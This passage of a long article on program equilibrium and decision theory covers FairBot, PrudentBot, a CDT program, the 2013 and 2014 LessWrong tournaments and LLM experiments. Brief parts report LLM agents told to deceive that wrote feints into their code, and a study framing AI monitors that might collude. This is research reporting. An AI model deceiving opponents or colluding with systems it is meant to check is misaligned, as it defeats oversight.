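| CliqueBot and CDT program | D, D | The texts differ, and defecting is the best reply |
| FairBot and itself | C, C | Löbian circle |
| FairBot and PrudentBot | C, C | FairBot passes PrudentBot's test, then Löbian circle |
| PrudentBot and itself | C, C | It passes its own test, then Löbian circle |
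| CDT program and FairBot or PrudentBot | D, D | There is no proof that the CDT program cooperates |
| CDT program and itself | D, D | Defecting is dominant |

### The CDT program and the constant defector

The CDT program's row and column match the constant defector's in every cell, so the other programs treat the two alike. The inference module that won 300 points against a constant Rock player is useless here, because the program defects whether or not the module can prove what the opponent does. The module proves that the constant cooperator cooperates but can't prove what FairBot does, and the program defects against both.

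Barasz and colleagues proved that modal agents respond only to behaviour, so no modal agent could treat the two programs differently. Only a rival that inspects their text could reward one and punish the other.

Two CDT programs form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against one that always defects. But both programmers would gain by switching together, for example to FairBot. A strong Nash equilibrium rules out such joint improvements as well as individual ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma itself has no strong equilibrium, but *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that the game between programmers does, with FairBot against PrudentBot as an example.

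The CDT program's one-point deficit against FairBot depends on self-play and the number of constant cooperators. Without self-play, the constant defector, CliqueBot, FairBot and the CDT program tie at 7, while PrudentBot wins with 8 and the constant cooperator gets 2. With self-play and one extra constant cooperator, FairBot and the CDT program both get 11. With two extra, the CDT program gets 14 and FairBot 13, though PrudentBot gets 16.

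### Changing the mix of opponents

A formula can replace these separate cases. Suppose a program's opponents are drawn from a large field in which a share *c* are constant cooperators, *f* are FairBots and *p* are PrudentBots, and all the others defect against it. The CDT program gets 3 from each constant cooperator and 1 from everyone else:

3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c

FairBot gets 2 from all three kinds of cooperative program and 1 from the rest:

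2(c + f + p) + (1 − c − f − p) = 1 + c + f + p

PrudentBot gets 3 from the constant cooperators, 2 from FairBots and copies of itself, and 1 from the rest:

3c + 2(f + p) + (1 − c − f − p) = 1 + 2c + f + p

So the CDT program outscores FairBot exactly when *c* is greater than *f* + *p*. It gains a point on FairBot whenever it meets a program that cooperates with everyone, and loses a point whenever it meets one that cooperates only conditionally. It never outscores PrudentBot, which averages *f* + *p* more. If half the programs are constant cooperators, a fifth are FairBots and a tenth are PrudentBots, the CDT program averages 2, FairBot 1.8 and PrudentBot 2.3.

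CliqueBot averages 1 + 2*c* + *k*, where *k* is the share of exact copies of itself, so it beats the CDT program by *k*. Adding a space to the code of half those copies would halve this advantage.

PrudentBot's lead over the CDT program depends on which opponents enter. Consider a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with the CDT program, which defects and gets 3, but defects against PrudentBot, which gets only 1. With enough of these opponents, the CDT program would win. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs that punish things like cooperating with FairBot to turn up naturally. They expect mainly opponents that ignore predictions and opponents that respond to them meaningfully, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against those two kinds. They admit that they have no formal version of this argument.

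The formulas also assume that the programs can read each other's code. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT doing better than CDT* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses an example by Wei Dai in which they can't. One causal agent plays 99 agents that follow logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Each logical agent cooperates because it knows that the other logical agents will choose as it does. It also cooperates with the causal agent, because it can't tell which opponent that is. With the payoffs used here, the causal agent defects and gets 99 × 3 = 297. Each logical agent gets 98 × 2 = 196 from the other logical agents and nothing from the causal agent. That is still more than the 99 each would get if they all defected.

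If the programs can read each other's code and FairBots replace the 99 agents, each FairBot gets 196 points from the other FairBots and 1 from the CDT program, for a total of 197. The CDT program gets 1 point from every match, for a total of 99. It plays exactly as before, but scores 198 points less because its opponents can read its code.

### Opponents that cooperate at random

Suppose an opponent ignores everyone's code and cooperates with probability *q*, where *q* is less than 1. The CDT program defects and averages

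3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

FairBot and PrudentBot get the same payoff, because no proof exists that such an opponent will cooperate. If these random cooperators make up a share *r* of the field, all three programs' averages change by the same amount, so the CDT program gains no advantage from them.

FairBot's score therefore jumps from 2 against an opponent that always cooperates to an average of 2.98 against one that cooperates 99% of the time. In the earlier example, half the field were constant cooperators, and the CDT program beat FairBot by 2 to 1.8. If those cooperators defect 1% of the time, the CDT program averages 1.99 and FairBot 2.29. FairBot gains almost half a point from this change because it no longer cooperates with them.

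The result depends on how strict FairBot is. A more lenient version might cooperate whenever its opponent provably cooperates with a probability of at least 95%. Against the 99% cooperator this version would average 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, a full point less than the CDT program. Oesterheld's simulating program also loses to the CDT program here, because the opponent makes a fresh random choice after the simulation. Ignoring the small chance that it cooperates without simulating, its average is

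2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q

which is *q* less than the CDT program gets. Random opponents therefore remove the CDT program's advantage over programs that require a proof of certain cooperation, but not over every program that tries to be fair.

### Newcomb's Problem as a match

orthonormal's version of Newcomb's Problem scales the prizes down, so that the opaque box is worth 100 when it is full and the transparent one is worth 1. As *Decision Theories* suggests, the predictor earns a payoff for a correct prediction. If that payoff is 1, the matrix is:

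| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Take both boxes** | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

A simple program for the predictor needs only one rule:

```
Predictor(code of game, role, code of X):
    if the inference module proves "X takes one box":
        fill the box
    otherwise:
        leave it empty
```

When X is the CDT program, the match goes like this:

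1. X reads the matrix by substitution. Taking both boxes pays 101 instead of 100 if the box is full, and 1 instead of 0 if it is empty.
2. Taking both boxes is therefore dominant, and X does so whether or not it can deduce the predictor's move.
3. A sound module can't prove that X takes one box, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and X gets 1.

The 101 in the matrix makes taking both boxes the better choice for X when the box is full, but X can never get that payoff from this predictor. The predictor fills the box only for programs that take one box, and the CDT program takes both.

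The predictor is FairBot with different labels on its moves. The CDT program therefore fails here for the same reason it scores only 1 against FairBot, but now it misses out on 99 points instead of one.

If taking one box counts as cooperating, the other five programs can play this match too. The constant cooperator, which came last in the Prisoner's Dilemma, takes one box and ties for first with 100. FairBot takes one box if it can prove that the predictor fills it. By Löb's theorem it can, so it also gets 100. PrudentBot does the same after checking that the predictor would leave the box empty for a program that always takes both. The constant defector takes both boxes and gets 1. So does CliqueBot, because the predictor's text is different from its own.

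The CDT program can still outscore FairBot if enough of the boxes are always full. Suppose a share *a* of the boxes are always full, a share *b* are filled by the predictor, and the rest are always empty. The CDT program averages 1 + 100*a*. FairBot gets 100 from the first two groups and 1 from the third, so it averages 1 + 99*a* + 99*b*. The CDT program does better only if *a* is more than 99 times *b*, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it needed only more constant cooperators than conditional ones.

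### Costs, time limits and errors

Proof searches take time, and if each one stops too early to find a Löbian circle, FairBot and PrudentBot defect against themselves and each other. FairBot's total would then fall from 9 to 7, one point below the CDT program's, because it would still find the simple proof that the constant cooperator cooperates and would cooperate in return. PrudentBot would fall to 8 and tie with the CDT program. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the limited-search versions of their programs might take impractically long to run.

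The ranking also changes if a program loses *t* points for each match in which it uses its inference module. PrudentBot's total becomes 10 − 6*t*, FairBot's 9 − 6*t* and the CDT program's 8 − 6*t*. CliqueBot makes no searches, so it keeps its 9 points and wins the tournament if *t* is more than one sixth. The constant defector overtakes FairBot when *t* exceeds one sixth and PrudentBot when *t* exceeds one third. It beats the CDT program for any positive *t*, since it makes the same moves without losing points for proof searches.

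Errors hurt the cooperative programs more than the CDT program. If a faulty module wrongly predicts that a defector will cooperate, FairBot cooperates and gets 0. The same can happen if the organisers send FairBot the wrong source code. The CDT program loses nothing from these errors because it defects in any case. FairBot plays three matches against defectors in the original table, so wrongly cooperating in one of them would erase its one-point lead.

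The totals also don't show how these programs would do in Chicken or the Battle of the Sexes, for which PrudentBot has no rule. Barasz and colleagues suggest that natural extensions of FairBot and PrudentBot would turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining, and they don't know how the programs should solve it. Three-player games are harder still. If three programs lose a prize unless a majority agrees on how to split it, any two can leave out the third.

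## Tournaments that were actually held

In the tournament worked by hand, PrudentBot won because it could prove what its opponents would do. In the first real contest of this kind, reported in Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), all 21 programs could read each other's source code, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

### The one-shot tournament of 2013

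Alex Mennen ran the contest on LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a function written in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, but not a copy of itself. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the hand-worked tournament. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The only prize was half a bitcoin for the winner.

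With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a program 1 point, and an opponent's cooperation is always worth 2. Each program played 20 matches, so its total was

20 + 2c − m

where c is the number of opponents that cooperated with it and m is the number it cooperated with. The winning program, by Margaret Sy, defected at random 80% of the time. In the contest it happened to cooperate only once, so its 39 points mean that ten opponents cooperated with it.

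A reader later reran the tournament 100 times. The table compares some of the entries, and its last two columns show averages over the reruns, calculated from the formula and what each program did. These averages assume that selbram's program always defected in the reruns, as it had in the contest.

| Entrant | Program | Contest score | Mean score in reruns | Opponents it cooperated with | Opponents that cooperated with it |
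|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperates with constant cooperators, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 | 3 | 10.0 |
| **selbram** | Copies its opponent's simulated move, subject to an extra check | 34 | 36.2 | 0 | 8.1 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defects 80% of the time at random | 39 | 35.0 | 4 | 9.5 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Tosses a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 | 10 | 11.2 |
| **rpglover64** | Tosses a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 | 10 | 11.0 |
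| **Three entrants** | Always cooperates | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 | 20 | 13.0 |

The original ranking depended a lot on luck. Margaret Sy's program cooperates with four opponents on average, and the chance that it cooperates with one or none is about 7%. The two coin-tossing programs behave identically and average about 32, but they scored 38 and 36 in the contest. The leaders in the reruns were Quinn's program, which had tied for seventh in the contest, and selbram's, which had tied for fourth. Both defected against almost every opponent.

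### Why reading the code paid so little

Few opponents in the table made their cooperation depend on being treated well. About 13 of the 20 cooperated with a program that always cooperates, and about 8 cooperated with selbram's program, which defected every time. Cooperating with everyone therefore gained the cooperation of about five more opponents, which added 10 points but meant giving up 20.

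Cooperating raises a program's score in this game only if it causes more than half of the opponents it cooperates with to switch from defecting to cooperating. One participant planned a program around this threshold but never submitted it. It would have analysed the opponent's code to estimate the probability, p, that its own choice could affect the opponent's. Cooperating gains 2p − 1 on average, so the program would have cooperated when p was at least one half. It would have defected against constant and random programs and cooperated with most programs that copy a simulated move. The participant later decided that, instead of p, the program should estimate how much its choice shifts the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

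Most programs that analysed their opponents did so by running them. This works badly against a program that moves at random, because its real move may differ from the simulated one. Running the opponent ten times would have exposed most random programs, and several entrants said afterwards that they would have added such a test if they had expected so many random programs. Margaret Sy's program scored 39 points. If every opponent had defected against it, it would have scored 19, one fewer than the last-placed entry.

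The more ambitious entrants had mainly prepared for each other. BloodyShrimp's program, which also tied for fourth, targeted opponents that avoid an endless regress by passing a slightly altered copy of themselves into a simulation. It recorded the length of the opponent's code and defected if the length changed. It scored 3 points against several opponents this way, but it also mutually defected with some programs that might have cooperated. selbram had expected to cooperate with many programs that copy a simulated move, but his extra check, meant to catch opponents that do not simulate properly, prevented his program from ever cooperating in the contest.

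Several entrants cooperated with constant cooperators on purpose. Mennen's announcement included a sample program that cooperates only with those who would cooperate with a constant cooperator, and many of the strategies people discussed beforehand used the same test. One entrant, nshepperd, took PrudentBot's two conditions and dropped the one that makes it exploit constant cooperators, for fear of failing such tests. Another simulated the strategies under discussion and found that a constant cooperator ranked quite high among them, so he submitted one. In all, three people submitted constant cooperators, and the most successful came 11th out of 21.

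Some entrants also made plain mistakes. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. HonoreDB removed most of a program at the last minute because parts of it did not work on Mennen's system. One entrant wrote a simple program, noticed that it cooperated with a constant defector and defected against itself, and submitted it anyway. Many people on the forum did not know Scheme, and one of those who entered a constant cooperator said his better ideas had been too hard to write in it.

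Some of the entries were explained by their authors or other readers, and none of those was a CDT program. Quinn's program cooperated with exactly the opponents that a best-replying program would exploit, and selbram's was built to copy its opponent. One reader remarked that submitting a constant defector "makes you a CDT agent". A constant defector would have made the same moves as the CDT program, but without reading the payoffs or deducing anything.

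Nobody entered a constant defector, but its score can be estimated. Another reader checked the seven programs that had cooperated with selbram's in the contest. Five of them would always have cooperated with a constant defector, one was Margaret Sy's random program, and the last would have defected. A constant defector would have gained 10 extra points from the five and an average of 2.4 from the three openly random programs, for a total of 32.4. Alternatively, subtracting 2 points from selbram's average of 36.2 for the program that would have defected gives about 34. A constant defector entered in selbram's place would have come between fourth and sixth on average.

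The CDT program might not have matched this. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which came last, cooperated with opponents whose code contained the word "quine", or contained neither "eval" nor "thread". A short constant defector passes this test, but a long program with a theorem prover might not. Programs that simulated the CDT program could also have run out of time while its inference module was still searching.

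In 2018 Oesterheld wrote a version of his randomly terminated simulator in Racket, the dialect of Scheme that Mennen had used, and tested it in another transparent Prisoner's Dilemma tournament.

### The repeated tournament of 2014

A year after Mennen's contest, another LessWrong user organised a repeated version in Haskell. Each match lasted 100 rounds. In each round, a program scored 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Programs could not read each other's code, but they could run the opponent on any history of moves to find its next move. They had five seconds for each move. The organiser offered to translate entries for people who did not know Haskell.

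Eleven programs took part. In each round, the remaining programs all played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest started the next round from zero. The tournament ended when one program was left or the survivors tied. The organiser ran it 1,000 times and ranked the programs by how often they came first.

| Result | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tie | 963 |
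| TatForTit wins | 32 |
| CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tie | 5 |

All of these programs simulated their opponents. The three most successful ones each tested whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if so, and usually defected if not. They cooperated with each other for the whole match, which gave each of them 600 points in a three-way final.

Simulation did not guarantee success. Pip, a program of almost 500 lines that sorted its opponents into types and searched a tree of decisions, never survived the first stage. Neither did SimpleTFTseerBot, which simulated the last round of each match. SimHatingTitForTat, which did no simulation, had the second-highest average in the first stage and survived that stage in every run. It cooperated first and then played tit-for-tat, repeating the opponent's previous move, for as long as the opponent did the same. A program that always defected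 never got past the first stage.

The elimination rounds changed this order. SimHatingTitForTat never won a tournament, because the weaker opponents it had done well against were gone by the later stages. TatForTit usually dropped out in the first stage, but in 32 runs it survived while VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot did not, and it won all 32 by defecting slightly earlier than its opponents were designed to handle. Against CheeseBot it defected in round 98, and both defected in the last two rounds, so it won the match 298 to 293. Cooperating throughout would have given them 300 each, so TatForTit gave up 2 points to make CheeseBot lose 7. Sacrificing points this way makes sense only if the aim is to finish ahead. orthonormal's imaginary tournament removes this motive by having enough prizes for everyone.

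### Best replies in a repeated game

Predicting the opponent matters more here than in the one-shot game, because a player's move causes the opponent's later moves. A causal decision theorist facing tit-for-tat should cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. This scores 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points, while constant defection scores 5 + 99 × 1 = 104.

DavidMonRoBot came closest to playing this way. It first checked whether its opponent seemed to be simulating it. If not, it simulated the match a few rounds ahead for each of its own moves and chose the move that led to the most points. Against SimHatingTitForTat, it cooperated until the last round and then defected. It used this method of prediction and best reply only against opponents it classed as simple, and played tit-for-tat against all the others. It also used no proofs and had no equilibrium to fall back on, so it was not a CDT program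 either.

Because of the same rule, DavidMonRoBot missed out on about 200 points against SimpleTFTseerBot. In the first round, SimpleTFTseerBot simulated what DavidMonRoBot would do in the last round if both had cooperated until then. SimpleTFTseerBot did not simulate any program in the last round, so DavidMonRoBot would class it as simple at that point and defect as the best reply. Since the simulation predicted this defection, SimpleTFTseerBot defected from the start, and both programs defected throughout the match. The last-round defection would have gained DavidMonRoBot 2 points. Its author worked this out from the match records after the tournament.

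CheeseBot's author described a simple program that uses such forecasts to keep both sides cooperating to the end. It defects for good after any defection. In round 98 it also simulates the last two rounds, and if its opponent would defect in either of them, it defects immediately. An opponent that plans to defect only in round 100 gets 3 points in each of the first 97 rounds, 0 in round 98 and 1 in each of the last two, for a total of 293. An opponent that intends to cooperate throughout gets 300. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Defecting in round 100 can't affect earlier rounds, but an agent that defects for this reason has already lost points because the simulation showed that it would.

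A full CDT program for the repeated game would treat complete 100-round strategies as its actions. If it could deduce that its opponent played tit-for-tat, it would get 302 points. Otherwise it would use its default and defect in every round, like the constant defector that never reached the second stage, because every Nash equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times leads to defection in every round. Its success would therefore depend on how many opponents its inference module could analyse.

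### Language models that read and write the programs

Entrants in 2013 had to write an analyser by hand in a few weeks. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used language models instead. They first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. Mennen's sample program uses a similar test.

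The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising familiar strategies by their names. Smaller models did much worse unless they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40% to 80% when it did. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that use random numbers, and the simulators of 2013 had also failed against such programs.

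An inference module that is wrong 12% of the time violates an assumption of the CDT program, but it could still be useful. Suppose a program plays Chicken against opponents that always make the same move, and replies to a prediction that is right 88% of the time. Against a driver who always goes straight, it averages 0.88, while the mixed equilibrium strategy averages 0.5. Against one who always swerves, it averages 2.88 instead of 2.5. It beats the mixed strategy in both cases as long as its predictions are right more than half the time. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test covers only programs facing a constant cooperator, and predicting a program that reads its opponent's code may be much harder.

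In their second experiment, language models wrote the competing programs. Two agents, both based on Kimi K2, each described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and the code, and wrote new programs. Each experiment repeated this cycle ten times and had ten independent runs. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

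Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to write feints into their code, while the honest agents relied on countermeasures and were the main users of direct imitation. Yet the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to settle on cooperation.

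An agent told only to maximise its payoff is not necessarily a best-replier. It knows that its opponent will read its program before writing the next one, so it has a reason to write code that influences the opponent. It is therefore in the position of orthonormal's programmer rather than the CDT program.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to the CDT program's. The algorithm holds one player's program fixed and has o4-mini write the best reply to it. It runs the new program and returns the errors and payoffs to the model, which revises the program. Then the players swap roles. The finished programs do not read any code, because the language model has already done so.

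The players always received the same payoff, so neither could gain at the other's expense. One of the three matrix games was the Climbing Game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The programs immediately reached the best cell, worth 11 to each player. They also found the best outcome in the other two matrix games, in one case after a single update. Best replies alone lead to the 11 cell only if the column player starts with column 1. If the column player starts with column 3, the best reply is row 3, which gives 5. The best reply to row 3 is column 2, which gives 6, and the best reply to column 2 is row 2, which gives 7. The players then stay there, because neither can gain by moving alone. Starting from column 2 also leads to 7. So either the first program already used the best action,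 or the model did more than reply to the code it was given.

Results were less stable in a harder task, where two agents had to meet at pieces of food on a grid and collect them together. Individual attempts came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages. The algorithm keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff it has seen, so it returned the pair from step 16. A self-interested player would not select programs by combined payoff, and the experiment does not show how the method would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

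### Programs with partial information

The 2013 and 2014 contests gave programs different kinds of access to each other, but their rules differed in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of access. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied access directly in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. With full transparency, the distribution assigns all the probability to the actual opponent. With no transparency, the distribution is the same for every opponent, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

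Their programs include a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. The researchers wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The match outcomes they report are therefore theorems, though some depend on an open question about how long a proof has to be. This avoids one problem in Mennen's tournament, where authors were sometimes wrong about what their own programs would do.

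In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs that score above average become more common and the others become rarer. A CDT program would defect at every level of transparency, but its opponents can defect against it specifically only if they know something about it.

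Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation here as a danger, because their players represent AI systems that are supposed to check on each other but might collude instead. In that setting, the designer wants a program that always defects, meaning that it reports the other's misconduct.

### Small fields and single prizes

Repeating a tournament removes most of the luck. The three identical cooperators scored between 24 and 28 in Mennen's single run, but their averages over 100 runs were within 0.06 of each other. The choice of opponents also had a large effect, which repetition does not remove. Three or four simple entries could decide the order among the more elaborate ones. Without the three cooperators, selbram's program would lose 9 points and average about 27. BloodyShrimp's, which cooperated with them, would lose only 6 and average about 28, moving from fourth place to ahead of selbram's.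 With one more constant cooperator, selbram's program would tie with Quinn's for first place.

A single tournament, in which people write their programs once while guessing at each other's plans, also gives little evidence about what would happen in the next one. Readers of Mennen's results expected a second tournament to be full of programs that detect random players and defect against them. Some suggested running several generations in which successful programs multiply, so that a program would have to do well against other successful ones. Others wanted the organiser to add standard opponents, including a constant defector, as a baseline.

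A single prize also rewards erratic play. If a program decides whether to cooperate by tossing a fair coin, the number of times it cooperates over 20 matches has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Its score varies by that much from its own choices alone, and by more because its opponents react to simulated tosses. A program that averages 32 would lose a long contest against one that averages 37, but it may win a short one. Some entrants probably chose random moves for this reason, since they knew there would be only one run.

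Quinn added his nine-second delay because of the same prize. An opponent that tried to run his program twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection, while Quinn would get 1 either way. One reader proposed replacing the bitcoin with something unlimited, such as forum karma, and giving it to each entrant in proportion to their score. The incentives would then be closer to those in causal decision theory's usual problems, where an agent cares about its payoff, not its rank.

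Software errors can distort a contest even when the entries are sound. Before the 2014 tournament, a participant wrote a joke program that was supposed to simulate its opponent and do the opposite, and it beat nearly all of the sample programs. Another participant traced this result to a bug in the function that stopped simulations after a time limit. When one timed simulation ran inside another, the function could stop the wrong one.

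The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor test of the CDT program, because defecting is its best reply whatever it predicts. A contest that included Chicken or the Battle of the Sexes would show whether the program's inference module improves its score, and whether rivals exploit its willingness to adapt. Lin and colleagues used coordination games, but the players had identical payoffs, so no program could gain by exploiting another.

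Entrants would also need opponents they can analyse. One reader of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* suggested letting entrants attach statements about their programs, with proofs that the organiser's computer would check before the matches. An inference module could then use the statements without finding the proofs itself. "I always cooperate" would be easy to certify, but a promise to cooperate with whoever makes the same promise is harder, because no algorithm can recognise every statement that is logically equivalent to it. The reader concluded that entrants would have to meet beforehand to agree on the exact wording.

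## Whether a tournament score counts against causal decision theory

No program that implements causal decision theory is known to have entered a real tournament, so critics rely on matches worked out by hand. They treat the theory's low scores in those matches as a reason to reject it. Its defenders accept the scores but deny that they reveal a fault in the theory.

### The argument from the score

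The critics' argument has four steps:

1. The payoffs depend only on what the two programs output, so no program earns a bonus for the way it reasons.
2. Every program gets the same information, which is the code of both players and of the game.
3. Other programs earn more. Against FairBot, a copy of FairBot gets 2 points and the CDT program gets 1. Against Newcomb's predictor, they get 100 and 1.
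4. A decision theory is supposed to get agents more of what they want, so a theory whose program earns less is a worse theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for functional decision theory on the fourth step. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) quotes their claim that "utility has primacy". They also imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones who might otherwise adopt the "correct" theory and end up worse off.

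A reader of *Decision Theories* objected that no program could pass a test like this, because somebody can always fill the tournament with opponents that defect against that program alone. In reply, orthonormal gave a fairness condition under which a match counts only if both programs are real attempts to earn as much as possible and their payoffs depend only on the outputs. An opponent written to punish one particular program fails the first requirement.

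FairBot comes close to meeting this condition. It checks only whether it can prove that X cooperates in this match, so X's reasons don't matter. The exception is when X cooperates only after a calculation too long for FairBot's proof search. FairBot then defects, and X loses points even though it cooperated. This exception doesn't apply to the CDT program, which defects.

FairBot is less clearly designed to earn as much as possible, since it earns one point less than it could against a program that always cooperates. But no program can earn more than 2 points against FairBot, so a programmer who expects to meet FairBots has a good reason to submit one.

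PrudentBot is a harder case because it treats the constant cooperator and FairBot differently, though both cooperate with it. It cooperates with FairBot but not with the constant cooperator, because of what each would do against a constant defector. TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with constant defectors, also bases its move on what its opponent would do against one. A rule that only X's actual output may count would exclude both PrudentBot and TrollBot. To keep PrudentBot and exclude TrollBot, orthonormal has to appeal to the programmer's motives, which aren't in the code. The argument from the score doesn't need PrudentBot, though, because the CDT program already falls behind against FairBot.

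### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that fairness has a neutral definition. Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair if, roughly, the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. Causal decision theorists can reply that Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. They can say the same about a match with FairBot, because X's payoff depends on FairBot's move as well as X's own, and X's output doesn't cause FairBot's move.

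In a comment under his post, Schwarz suggests comparing theories across many decision problems, no matter how the agents came to face them. In a tournament, this would mean comparing a program's payoff with the most it could have got against the move its opponent made. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program loses exactly one point by this measure each time it cooperates. In the six-program tournament, the CDT program and the constant defector therefore lose nothing and now tie for first place, while CliqueBot loses 1 point, PrudentBot 2, FairBot 3 and the constant cooperator 6.

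But some of these lost points were never available. Another commenter argued that if predictors are perfect, most of the situations in which functional decision theorists do worse can't arise. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. A FairBot with a sound inference module is not fallible in this way, so no program can get 3 points from it. FairBot does lose a point against the constant cooperator, but it doesn't lose one by cooperating with its own copy, since defecting would not have earned it 3 points.

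### What a causal programmer would submit

Causal decision theorists have a better reply, which starts from the fact that the programmer, unlike the program, chooses early enough to affect what Y does. If Q stands for the program that the rival may have submitted, the programmer should submit the program P with the highest value of

EU(P) = Σ P(Q) · U(P, Q)

where P(Q) is the probability of Q, and U(P, Q) is what program P earns against it. This is Lewis's formula applied to submissions. It holds fixed which program the rival submitted, but not what that program outputs, because the output depends on the code it reads.

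Suppose the rival has submitted FairBot with probability *f*, and a constant defector otherwise. Submitting the CDT program earns 1 in both cases, while submitting FairBot earns 1 + *f* on average. Under unmodified causal decision theory, then, anyone who thinks there is any chance of meeting FairBot should submit FairBot instead of the CDT program.

The reader who objected to the idea of a best program had recommended this calculation. The reader thought that programs that can read each other's code are playing a "Meta-Dilemma" that only looks like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the properly defined game is the one between programmers. Someone who replied under the post agreed that it is a different game, just as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma differs from the one-shot version. They added that some real conflicts are closer to the version with readable code, such as a cold war in which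 each side has spies in the other's government.

Causal and functional decision theory can still disagree after the decision is moved to the programmer, if someone predicts the submission beforehand. Suppose the organisers study the programmers before anyone writes any code. They put 100 points in a sealed box for each programmer they expect to submit a program that takes only that box. Each program can take the box alone, or the box and one extra point. The submission can't affect what is in the box, so a causal programmer submits a program that takes both. A programmer who follows functional decision theory submits one that takes only the box. If the organisers predicted both submissions correctly, the causal programmer gets 1 point and the other gets 100. The reader had anticipated this, remarking that if programmers could read each other's minds, the problem would just move up a level.

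### Program equilibrium

The game between programmers is the submission game. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this game has many more equilibria than the game the programs play. His theorem uses each player's threat value, the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to when the player makes a best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat value is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1, and gets exactly 1 if the opponent also defects.

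Take any pair of strategies, which may be mixed, that gives each player at least their threat value. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium has the same payoffs. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The proof uses a version of CliqueBot:

1. Let *s* and *t* be the strategies that the programmers want player 1 and player 2 to use.
2. Both submit the same program. If the opponent's text is identical to its own, the program plays *s* as player 1 or *t* as player 2. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that holds the opponent to their threat value.
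3. The texts match, so the programs play *s* and *t*.
4. A programmer who submits anything else gets at most their threat value, which is no more than they were already getting.

So neither programmer gains by switching programs. No program equilibrium can give a player less than their threat value, because the player could submit a program that guarantees that value.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one program cooperates with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*. Their average payoffs are 1 + 2*b* − *a* and 1 + 2*a* − *b*. Both are at least 1 as long as neither program cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Mutual cooperation meets this condition and gives each program 2. The condition also holds if one program always cooperates and the other does so half the time, in which case the first gets 1 and the second gets 2.5. In Chicken the threat value is also 1,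 so programmers can sustain mutual swerving, which gives each driver 2, even though it is not an equilibrium of Chicken itself.

This is ordinary game theory, with "submit this program" in place of "cooperate". Each programmer makes a best reply to the other, as causal decision theory recommends. But the theorem only identifies which outcomes programmers could sustain, not which one they will reach. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. And if the programmers do agree to cooperate, their cooperation is as brittle as CliqueBot's, because their programs' texts must match exactly.

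Tennenholtz's programmers also know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider players with private information, which can prevent cooperation even when players can make commitments. They add a device that lets players disclose their information conditionally, and prove a folk theorem for games with this device.

### Conditional commitments between countries

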